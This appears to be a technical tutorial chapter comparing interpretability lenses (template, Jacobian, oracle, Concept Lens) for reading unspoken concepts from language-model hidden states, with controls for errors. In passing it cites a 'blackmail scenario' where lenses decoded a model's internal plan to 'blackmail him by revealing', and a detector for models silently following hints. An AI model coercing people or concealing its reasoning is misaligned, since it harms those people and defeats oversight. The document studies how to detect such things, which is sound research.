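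### Why templates resemble Jacobian directions

Gurnee and colleagues motivate the method with Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian (normally distributed) variables. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a differentiable function, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[ g(x)(x − μ) ]

where E means the average and ∇g is the gradient of g. A case with one number is easy to check. If x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and g(x) = 0.5 + 0.1x, the slope is 0.1 everywhere. On the right, the average of g(x) × x is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4, and dividing by the variance also gives 0.1.

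Now let x be the hidden state and g(x) the probability that the next word is w. The left side is the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on that probability, which is close to what the Jacobian lens calculates for a single-token word. The right side needs no gradients. If p_w is the average probability of w, and μ_w is the average hidden state when each state counts in proportion to the probability of w, then

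E[ g(x)(x − μ) ] = p_w (μ_w − μ)

With λ = 0, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives p_w × t_w. The factor p_w changes only the length, so the result points in the same direction as the template.

The assumptions don't hold exactly. Hidden states aren't Gaussian, and the probability of the next word also depends on hidden states at earlier positions, which attention can read. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the two gradients differ slightly, because the lemma uses the gradient of the output probability while the Jacobian lens uses the gradient of the final hidden state.

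The method also differs from the lemma in other ways. It averages passages written for one word, whereas the lemma weights all hidden states by the model's probabilities. It also covers only the next word, while the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions.

Templates measure association, so if the model usually represents "leaf" when it is about to output "photosynthesis", the template for "photosynthesis" may partly detect "leaf". The Jacobian lens is less likely to do this because it estimates the effect of changing the hidden state.

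### What the template lens recovered

In the blackmail scenario, the template lens returned "blackmail" at the same position and layer where the Jacobian lens returned "black" and "ext". On a question that required photosynthesis as an intermediate step, the template lens ranked "photosynthesis" at or near the top, while the Jacobian lens's best result was "phot".

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether changing the hidden states along these directions changes the model's answer. They asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and the model answered "Russian". They then swapped the amounts of the "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" templates in the hidden states. If a hidden state is 3 × Tchaikovsky + 1 × Beethoven + a remainder, the swap changes it to 1 × Tchaikovsky + 3 × Beethoven + the same remainder. After the swap, the model answered "German". The reverse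 swap on a question about Beethoven changed the answer from "German" to "Russian". Swapping the Jacobian directions for the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", had neither effect.

Single examples are easy to cherry-pick, so the larger tests are more important. They used questions whose unspoken intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. The readout test measured how often the concept appeared in the top ten across 126 questions. The swap test used 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with more than one token. In both tests, the Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

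On single-token concepts, the two lenses performed similarly. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and slightly better at swapping in these tests, but the reverse was true on another set of 50 questions. If the 126 questions were spread evenly over the four lengths, a score of 50% at one length would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Tests this small can show a sharp drop, but they can't reliably rank two similar lenses.

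Gurnee and colleagues describe several defects:

- In early layers, the template lens sometimes "skips" to the final answer before the model has worked through the intermediate concept. The tuned lens has the same problem, since both methods learn what tends to come next.
- At the final layer, the model's actual next word was in the top ten only 67% of the time, even when the word was on the list. Normalising the hidden state first helped somewhat.
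- A few words ranked highly in many texts where they were irrelevant. Removing them from the list worked, but it also means that the lens can no longer detect them.
- The list is fixed in advance, and each word on it takes a few hundred runs of the model.

### An independent test on open models

Gong and colleagues rebuilt the template lens for five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used 200 passages for each of 38,400 entries from Open English WordNet, a dictionary database. They then tested it on the same 2,400 sentences with hidden concepts that they had used for Concept Lens.

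Only 25.7% of the hidden concepts were on the list. The lens can't find anything else, so

share found = share on the list × share found among those on the list

For Llama 3.1 8B, the list contained 25.7% of the concepts, and the lens put 77.4% of those in the top ten, which is 19.9% of the full set. Across all five models, the lens put 77% to 91% of the listed concepts in the top ten, but only 19.9% to 23.5% of the full set. Low word coverage lowers the results of single-token readouts in the same way. A list of 12,800 entries, close to the size of the original, would have contained only 10.8% of the concepts.

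The test was unusually difficult for a fixed word list. Only 37% of the sentences had a single written word as the target. The rest had phrases of two to four words, and many targets were names of people, places and organizations, which a dictionary covers poorly. A list drawn from the texts under study could cover many more of the relevant words. The top-ten scoring was lenient, though, because it counted a success at any layer in the preset band, as in the Concept Lens results.

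When Gong and colleagues added the missing right answers to the template lens's list, it put the right answer in the top ten 67.5% to 80.8% of the time. Concept Lens did better in all five models when they added the missing answers to its list too. However, part of the difference may come from the number of candidates. Each method ranked the answer against its own list as well as the ordinary vocabulary, and the template lens's list had tens of thousands of entries, while Concept Lens's was much shorter.

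The swap results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. A swap counted as clean if the new concept's answer entered the top ten and the old answer left it. Template swaps were clean in 1.4% to 9.8% of trials, more often than random directions (0.8% to 1.6%) but far less often than Concept Lens (15.7% to 59.4%). The old answer stayed in the top ten in 41% to 92% of the same trials.

The models, prompts and scoring all differed from Anthropic's, so the disagreement may have several causes. One may be that a good direction for reading a word is a poor one for changing it. In the two-number example, the hidden states before "photosynthesis" shift by (2, 1), but the template is (0.5, 1). Removing the shift's component along the template leaves (1.2, −0.6), which is 60% of the shift's original length. In real hidden states, the variances are probably more uneven, so more of the old concept could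 remain.

A prebuilt template lens for Qwen3.6 27B is available on the *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* page. It has 13,174 entries, or 13,731 in a version with extra phrases, and these include "ice cream" and "New Zealand". The larger version stores 5,120 numbers per entry at each of 64 layers, or about 9 GB at two bytes per number. It scores by cosine similarity rather than dot product, so its rankings can differ from those of the original formula.

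### Reading phrases that nobody listed

It is possible to list every useful word for a narrow subject, but not every phrase, so Gurnee and colleagues developed the oracle lens, which uses two additional trained models. The first, the reconstructor, learns from existing templates to turn any phrase into a template-like direction. They then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to train the second, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given hidden state. The oracle gets a higher reward when a combination of the phrases' directions is closer to that hidden state.

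The combination adds the phrases' directions, each multiplied by a weight that must be zero or positive. For example, if two phrases have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the hidden state (3, 1) is 2 × the first plus 1 × the second, so the lens returns the phrases with weights 2 and 1.

The method was built for Claude Haiku 4.5. In most of the published examples, it returned ten four-token phrases. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail scenario, these included "blackmail him by revealing". Just before a faulty program returned its result, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which correctly described the bug.

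At most positions, the phrases resembled the upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and similar points, they often described the situation instead. The researcher still has to decide whether a word in a phrase is the current word, an upcoming one or a comment on the text.

On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance in the whitened hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this method produces fewer fabrications than the natural language autoencoders described earlier, because the oracle and the reconstructor can't adapt to each other during training. This is plausible, but the published examples don't test it. The researchers also selected these examples, and for two of the nine they show the best of five attempts.

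Concept Lens avoids both the fixed list and the extra models. In effect, it automates fragment matching and uses the model itself as the dictionary:

1. It takes high-ranking tokens from the Jacobian lens or R-lens as possible first tokens.
2. It gives the model the original text and one of these tokens, and asks it to complete the phrase.
3. It puts each completed phrase into a fixed prompt, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris."
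4. It averages the hidden states over selected tokens of that sentence, after subtracting their usual values. Everything except the phrase is constant, so what remains should reflect the phrase.
5. It compares this vector with the original hidden state and ranks the phrases alongside ordinary tokens.

Step 2 could simply produce phrases that suit the text. To test whether the ranking depends on the hidden state, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced each hidden state with one from a paired sentence about a different concept. This reduced how often the right phrase ranked in the top ten from 60.5–87.0% to 0.7–10.1%. The comparison included only pairs for which the method had already proposed both phrases, so it supports the scoring step but not the proposals.

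The proposed candidates are the weak point. With the R-lens, using the lens fragment raised the share of right answers among the candidates in four of the five models, for example from 43.0% to 63.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3.6 27B, it lowered the share from 61.7% to 43.0%.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In Qwen3 14B, the complete method with the Jacobian lens put the right phrase in the top ten for 31.5% of the original sentences. When Gong and colleagues rewrote about 1,500 of those sentences as questions or instructions, the rate was between 0.3% and 4.2%, depending on the wording. In Gemma 3 12B, the rate on the same rewritten prompts stayed between 43% and 56%. Researchers should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a model isn't using a concept.

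### Cost, vocabulary and evidence

In the table, an A100-hour is one hour of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip. The A100-hour figures for the last three methods come from Gong and colleagues.

| Method | What it can return | Preparation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment matching | Dictionary words that begin with a high-ranking token | A word list | Often ambiguous; models given the prompt and right first token complete 89.9% of phrases |
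| Jacobian lens | Vocabulary entries | Gradients for 10 to 1,000 prompts | Good on single-token concepts, much worse on longer ones |
| Template lens | Words and phrases on a fixed list | 20–30 A100-hours and $1,500–$2,000 for generating text | 77–91% of listed concepts in the top ten; conflicting results on swaps |
| Oracle lens | Phrases of a set length, with no list | About 2,000–4,000 A100-hours for one layer | 31% of whitened variance explained; selected examples |
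| Concept Lens | Phrases that the model proposes | 0.1 A100-hours, plus an existing lens | 23–62% of concepts in the top ten; sensitive to wording |

The Jacobian lens can be slow to prepare because it needs one gradient calculation per prompt for each number in the hidden state. With 5,120 numbers and 1,000 prompts, that is 5.12 million calculations, although each one covers all layers and a computer can run many at once. The ready-made lenses on Hugging Face used 25 prompts, which reduces the total to 128,000. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial chapter, reports a preparation time of about 11 hours on a laptop for 100 prompts and a small model with 0.8 billion parameters.

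But the 5.12 million calculations provide a direction for every token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, that is about 34 calculations per direction, while a template takes about 200 runs of the model and a passage for each run.

Templates are practical for a short list of suspected words. Fifty words with 200 passages each would take 10,000 runs. The covariance matrix is harder to estimate from so few passages, because it has about 13 million distinct entries for hidden states of 5,120 numbers. It would be better to estimate the mean and covariance from a larger, more varied set of passages and reuse them for each new word.

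The list should include some single-token words, because these have Jacobian directions for comparison. If the templates for "water" and "lake" rank those words about as well as their Jacobian directions do in the same texts, the passages and the covariance estimate are probably good enough to try on "photosynthesis". When the researcher has no suspected words, finding candidates with Concept Lens takes less work, and a template can then provide a second measurement of the best ones.

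## Checking a word-level reading for errors and omissions

A readout returns a best match for any hidden state, even one that represents no word. Before trusting a decoded word, a researcher needs to know how often the readout is wrong and how many words it misses.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Count the words that each filter removes | Applying results from easy words to all words |
| Look for the word in other languages and scripts, and score them evenly | Missing a word that appears in another form, or favouring one language |
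| Compare with a ranking by frequency alone | Counting common tokens as correct readings |
| Try nonwords, unrelated hidden states and shuffled labels | Finding words that aren't there |
| Change the hidden state and measure the effect | Assuming that the model uses every word a readout can find |
| Multiply the success rate by the word list's coverage | Treating a word the readout missed as absent from the model |

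### Which words the test included

Many studies test only single-token words so that each correct answer has its own score. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to test whether Llama 2 passes through English when it works in other languages. They searched the model's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, whose English translations were also single tokens. They then translated these words into German, French and Russian.

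They dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word. For example, "photographier" and "photograph" both begin with "photo", so a high score for "photo" wouldn't show which language it belonged to. They also dropped words that the translation program rendered inconsistently. This left the following words, to which they later added an Estonian set:

| Language | Words kept | Single tokens in Llama 2 |
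|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 |
| German | 104 | 45 |
| French | 56 | 31 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 |

The Chinese results apply to common nouns with a short, exact English equivalent, and are weak evidence about verbs, names or technical terms. The French results are narrower still, because only 56 of the original 139 words remain. The Russian list lost far fewer words, and few Russian words start with the same letters as their English equivalents because the alphabets differ. Most of the missing French words therefore probably resembled their English equivalents, so the results can't show how Llama 2 handles such pairs.

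Outside Chinese, most of the words take several tokens. Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a word, so the total for "flower" includes the probabilities of "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as that of "flower" itself. Because "f" also begins thousands of other words, this total is an upper limit on the word's probability and can be far too high. The same rule counts the probability of a Chinese character's first byte, and the first byte of 花 ("flower") begins 4,096 different characters.

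*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for names. It scores a person, place or organization by the first token of each content word in the name and keeps the best rank, so a name with three content words has three chances to rank well. It drops any token that two candidates in the same question share, and leaves candidates with no remaining tokens out of the statistics. This avoids ambiguous matches but makes some names harder to test. If the candidates were North Korea and South Korea, for instance, only "North" and "South" would remain, and both words have many other uses.

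A study should therefore report how many words it started with and how many each filter removed. It also helps to compare the kept and dropped words by length and frequency. To support a claim about multi-token words, a study needs to test such words and score the whole word rather than its beginning.

### Words in another language or script

A readout may contain the right word in a form that the researcher isn't looking for. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy words from one script into another. When Llama 2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed the romanised pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40, and the Devanagari characters only later.

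A search for Devanagari or for the English word "tiger" would have missed the word in those layers. Romanised pieces can also be misleading. When the model converted the Hindi word for "rain" (barish) into Cyrillic, one of the pieces was "bar", which a researcher could easily mistake for the English word.

Gurgurov and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often a romanised piece was the lens's top prediction with a probability above 0.1. They found such pieces at noticeable rates in five models and with several target scripts. They examined only the last ten layers, where the readings were legible, so the counts don't show when the romanised forms first appear.

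The tokenizer also affects what a researcher can see. Llama 2 has single tokens for Devanagari characters, but Llama 3 splits them into bytes, so its readings break up into fragments. A model that splits characters into bytes could seem not to represent a Hindi word even if it represents the word as well as a model with single-character tokens does.

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) looked for each word in 13 languages at once. They added up the probabilities of its synonyms in each language and applied a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Aya-23 8B was trained on a balanced mix of languages. When it translated from English to Chinese, Japanese tokens appeared in layers 20 to 27. In Llama 3.1 8B, English dominated until the last layers.

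Some of the Japanese signal may be Chinese, because the two languages share characters such as 山, which means "mountain" in both. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap probably remains in their data. They report that Aya-23 differs significantly from Llama in eight of the 13 languages, but they name only seven. Aya-23 officially supports 11 of the languages and Llama 3.1 supports six, so part of the difference may reflect how well each model handles them.

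Schut and colleagues handled the overlap by marking words that are spelled the same in English and the other language, such as "water" in Dutch. A lens can't show which language such a word belongs to. This problem doesn't arise in Mandarin, where the English equivalent appeared for 41% of generated words in Aya-23 35B and 71% in Gemma 2 27B.

Uneven splitting can bias a comparison between languages in either direction. Suppose a hidden state represents nothing relevant, and every token gets a background probability of 0.002. If English has eight acceptable tokens for a word and Chinese has two, English gets 0.016 and Chinese gets 0.004, so English looks four times as strong. But if the researcher accepts only whole words, a heavily split language gets no score for most of its words. One remedy is to subtract, for each language, the total for unrelated words with the same number of acceptable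 tokens.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization also affects the model itself. When Llama 2 repeated a Chinese word, Chinese rose in the readout as early as English, but when it repeated a German, French or Russian word, English rose first. They attribute this difference to Chinese having its own tokens. But Estonian behaved like Chinese in this task although only one of its 99 words was a single token, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

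The output matrix may also bias the reading, because a longer row gives larger scores at the same angle to the hidden state. In Llama 2 70B, the rows have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so a row one standard deviation longer than average scores about 15% higher. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, suggests that English tokens may have slightly longer rows, which would put more of them in a top-ten list. Comparing the average row lengths of the two languages would test this.

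The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so if that output is Chinese, the lens would tend to show the Chinese word in place of an English intermediate one. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens for this reason.

### Common tokens and the GPT-2 test

Commas, spaces and words like "the" are so often the correct prediction that a readout can score well by favouring them in every text. An independent researcher encountered this problem in 2026 while comparing the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium.

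The main test used 60 new prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, the researcher counted one narrow win for the Jacobian lens in 23 layers, with a rank of 221 against 220 for the logit lens. A lower rank is better, so this was a narrow loss unless the two numbers were swapped.

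GPT-2's last step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the text. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this amount had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens start with an advantage. When the researcher subtracted this amount and ranked the tokens again, the median rank of the right token at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910 with the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the Jacobian lens. A random ranking of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens would put the right token at about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens's original median of 2,759 had made a useless reading look much better than it was. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer.

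Token frequency also made one lens look better than it was. The researcher built this lens by keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in the Jacobian matrix, and it beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, and the top five were fillers such as commas and spaces. The numbers kept came mostly from two positions in GPT-2's hidden states that hold unusually large values regardless of the text.

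Three simple checks can reveal this kind of error:

- Rank the vocabulary by frequency alone, ignoring the hidden state, and score that ranking in the same way as the readout.
- Count how many different tokens come first across the test texts.
- Subtract each token's average score over unrelated texts. If "time" scores 8 here and 7.5 on average, while "photon" scores 6 here and 1 on average, "photon" is the more informative reading (these numbers are invented).

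The GPT-2 result doesn't refute the original claims for the Jacobian lens, partly because the main test measured next-token prediction. The model uses its output matrix to predict the next token, so this test favours the logit lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues mainly wanted to find concepts that a model uses without saying them. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than GPT-2, and GPT-2 may do little of the multi-step reasoning that produces such concepts.

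The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT.

A second GPT-2 test is harder to dismiss because it covered the next five tokens, and predicting later tokens is part of what the Jacobian lens is for. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave these tokens much lower probabilities than the logit lens did, by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more. The published figures show a smaller gap in GPT-2 medium at every distance (5.0 to 7.3 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 8 to 9 in GPT-2 small), although the researcher concluded that the gap widened in the larger model. The only new result in GPT-2 medium was that the gap increased with distance, so the test is poor evidence that the lens gets worse as models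 grow.

Too little data probably doesn't explain the losses. The researcher used 30 texts and then 150, while Gurnee and colleagues got good results with as few as 10. The choice of token positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text when fitting the lens improved its average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, although the lens still lost. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* left out the first four tokens when fitting a lens for Qwen3.6 27B, because the hidden states there were abnormally large.

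In the early to middle layers of that larger model, the Jacobian lens agreed better than the logit lens with the model's own ranking of possible answers, but the difference wasn't significant. The GPT-2 result is therefore a good reason to compare both lenses on the model under study, using words whose identity is known, before relying on either.

### Nonwords, unrelated vectors and shuffled labels

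A control applies the same procedure where there is no right answer to find, so every apparent success is a false positive. The false-positive rate is how often this happens.

Nonwords test whether the readout turns any series of tokens into a familiar word. Kaplan and colleagues' method of shuffling tokens between words produces suitable nonwords with the same number of tokens as the real words. If the repeat prompt returns "without" for "nonwith", for example, the output is a guess based on part of the spelling. If the model repeats nonwords as accurately as real words, the hidden state contains the spelling, but accurate repetition is not evidence that the model treats the real words as units.

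To test whether the answer comes from the hidden state or from the prompt and candidate words, the researcher keeps those the same and replaces the hidden state with one from a different text. If the answer comes from the hidden state, the success rate should fall sharply, as it did when Gong and colleagues swapped hidden states in their test of Concept Lens. The replacement should be a real hidden state from the same layer, since a vector of random numbers may fail only because it is unlike anything the model normally produces.

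To test the scoring, the researcher shuffles the correct labels among the items and repeats the whole analysis, including any training. If the score stays above chance, it depends on some shortcut, such as items that appear in both the training and the test data.

A reader's comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a related control. The commenter used a ready-made Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5 7B to detect when a model had followed a hint without saying so, and the lens scored 0.746 on new data. The control used matching texts without hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The commenter calls the lens's score of 0.591 on this control chance, but the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, lies entirely above 0.5. If 0.5 is chance on this measure, over a third of the lens's margin above chance (0.091 of 0.246) may come from differences between the texts that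 are unrelated to the hints.

The commenter also tried a simple method based only on which words the text contains, and it scored 0.690. The lens's lead of 0.056 over this method was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. Any study that claims to read something hidden should include a text-only comparison.

### Whether the model uses the word

A word can be readable without affecting the model's answer. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama 3.2, many words became easiest to read at layers where the model no longer needed them. Testing whether the model uses a word requires an intervention, such as activation patching or removing a direction from the hidden state.

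*Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* shows how a reading and an intervention can differ. The lowest common multiple of two numbers equals their product divided by their greatest common divisor (GCD). When the researchers asked Qwen3.6 27B for lowest common multiples, the token "gcd" appeared in the Jacobian lens on every question they tested. But the lens's direction for "gcd" had no causal effect on the answers.

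The researchers then built a direction for each value of the divisor by averaging the final hidden states of 20 questions with that divisor and subtracting the overall mean. For 27 and 90, whose divisor is 9, they replaced the direction for 9 with the one for 3. The model's answer changed from 270 to 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3. The word "gcd" had correctly indicated what the model was calculating, but the direction for that word did not encode the divisor's value.

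A failed intervention can therefore be misleading. The same researchers found that removing a lens direction from the hidden state usually did nothing, even where pushing the state further in the opposite direction changed the model's behaviour. They suggest that a lens direction only approximates the direction the model uses for the concept, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind, as in the template example. Pushing further can distort the rest of the state. Suppose the model stores a concept along (1, 0), the lens direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (1, 0). Removing the part along the lens direction leaves (0.64, −0.48). Removing 2.78 times as much leaves about (0, −1.33), which eliminates the concept but leaves a large unrelated component.

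Because the stronger push could change the output through either effect, the researchers repeated it with the directions of random tokens, each at the highest strength that kept the text coherent. The random tokens' directions had little or no effect on whether the model recognized a pun or a rhyme, while the directions for Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" reduced recognition.

Another problem is that suppressing a word's direction may do no more than stop the model from saying that word, so it's better to measure an effect that doesn't depend on the word. When the researchers suppressed a token meaning "most likely", they counted how often the model committed to a single answer, rather than how often it used hedging words.

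Questions with an unspoken intermediate step also help, but related words can still confuse the results. With the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", swapping "France" for another country might work only because the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap. To check this, the Anthropic reviewer compares that swap with a direct swap of the answer, "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate word was significantly more effective in the middle layers, which the overlap doesn't explain. In the reviewer's partial replication on Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so overlap remains a possible explanation for those prompts.

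The intervention must also test what the reading is taken to show. Gurgurov and colleagues copied the outputs of five attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B's runs on Hindi in Devanagari into its runs on romanised Hindi. When they did this at every generated token, the output switched to Devanagari for all 70 prompts. Copying the outputs of five random heads never had this effect. This is strong evidence that the heads control the choice of script, but it doesn't show that the model needs the romanised pieces as a step towards Devanagari. Gurgurov and colleagues treat readings of these pieces as evidence of what a researcher can decode, not of what the model uses. A direct test would suppress the romanised pieces during the conversion and check whether the output gets worse.

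Schut and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing their reading. They pushed hidden states towards a topic while the model wrote in a language other than English, and directions built from English sentences worked better than directions built from sentences in the output language. This supports their view that the models choose topic words in a form close to English, but it doesn't show that the model used any particular English word in a readout.

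### Estimating what the readout misses

A word can be missing from a reading because it isn't on the word list, because the readout failed to find it, or because the model doesn't represent it. A researcher can estimate the effect of the first two with the same multiplication as for the template lens. With invented numbers, suppose that a word list holds 70% of the relevant words and the readout finds 64% of those:

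0.70 × 0.64 = 0.448

The list contains 70% of the relevant words, and the readout finds 64% of those, or about 45% of all relevant words. Of the 55% missed, 30 percentage points are words missing from the list and 25 are listed words that the readout misses. Improving the readout from 64% to 80% would raise the total to 56%. Extending the list to 90% would raise it to 58% if the added words were as easy to find as the others, but they may not be, since words missing from a list are often rare.

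A readout can also miss information that doesn't resemble any token. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely Llama 2 70B's hidden states aligned with the rows of the output matrix, relative to how closely the rows aligned with one another. This ratio stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, even in layers where the lens gave clear English words. Much of each hidden state therefore had little effect on the lens's scores, although later layers could still use it.

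These misses and the false-positive rate from the controls determine how much a reading should change a researcher's mind. Suppose the readout finds 45% of the words a model represents and wrongly reports 5% of the words it doesn't. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that the model represented "blackmail", finding the word raises this to 90%:

(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.90

Not finding the word lowers the chance only to 37%, so its absence is weak evidence. The starting probability matters just as much when the readout reports a word. If the researcher had little reason to expect "blackmail" and gave it a 1% chance, finding the word would raise that only to about 8%.
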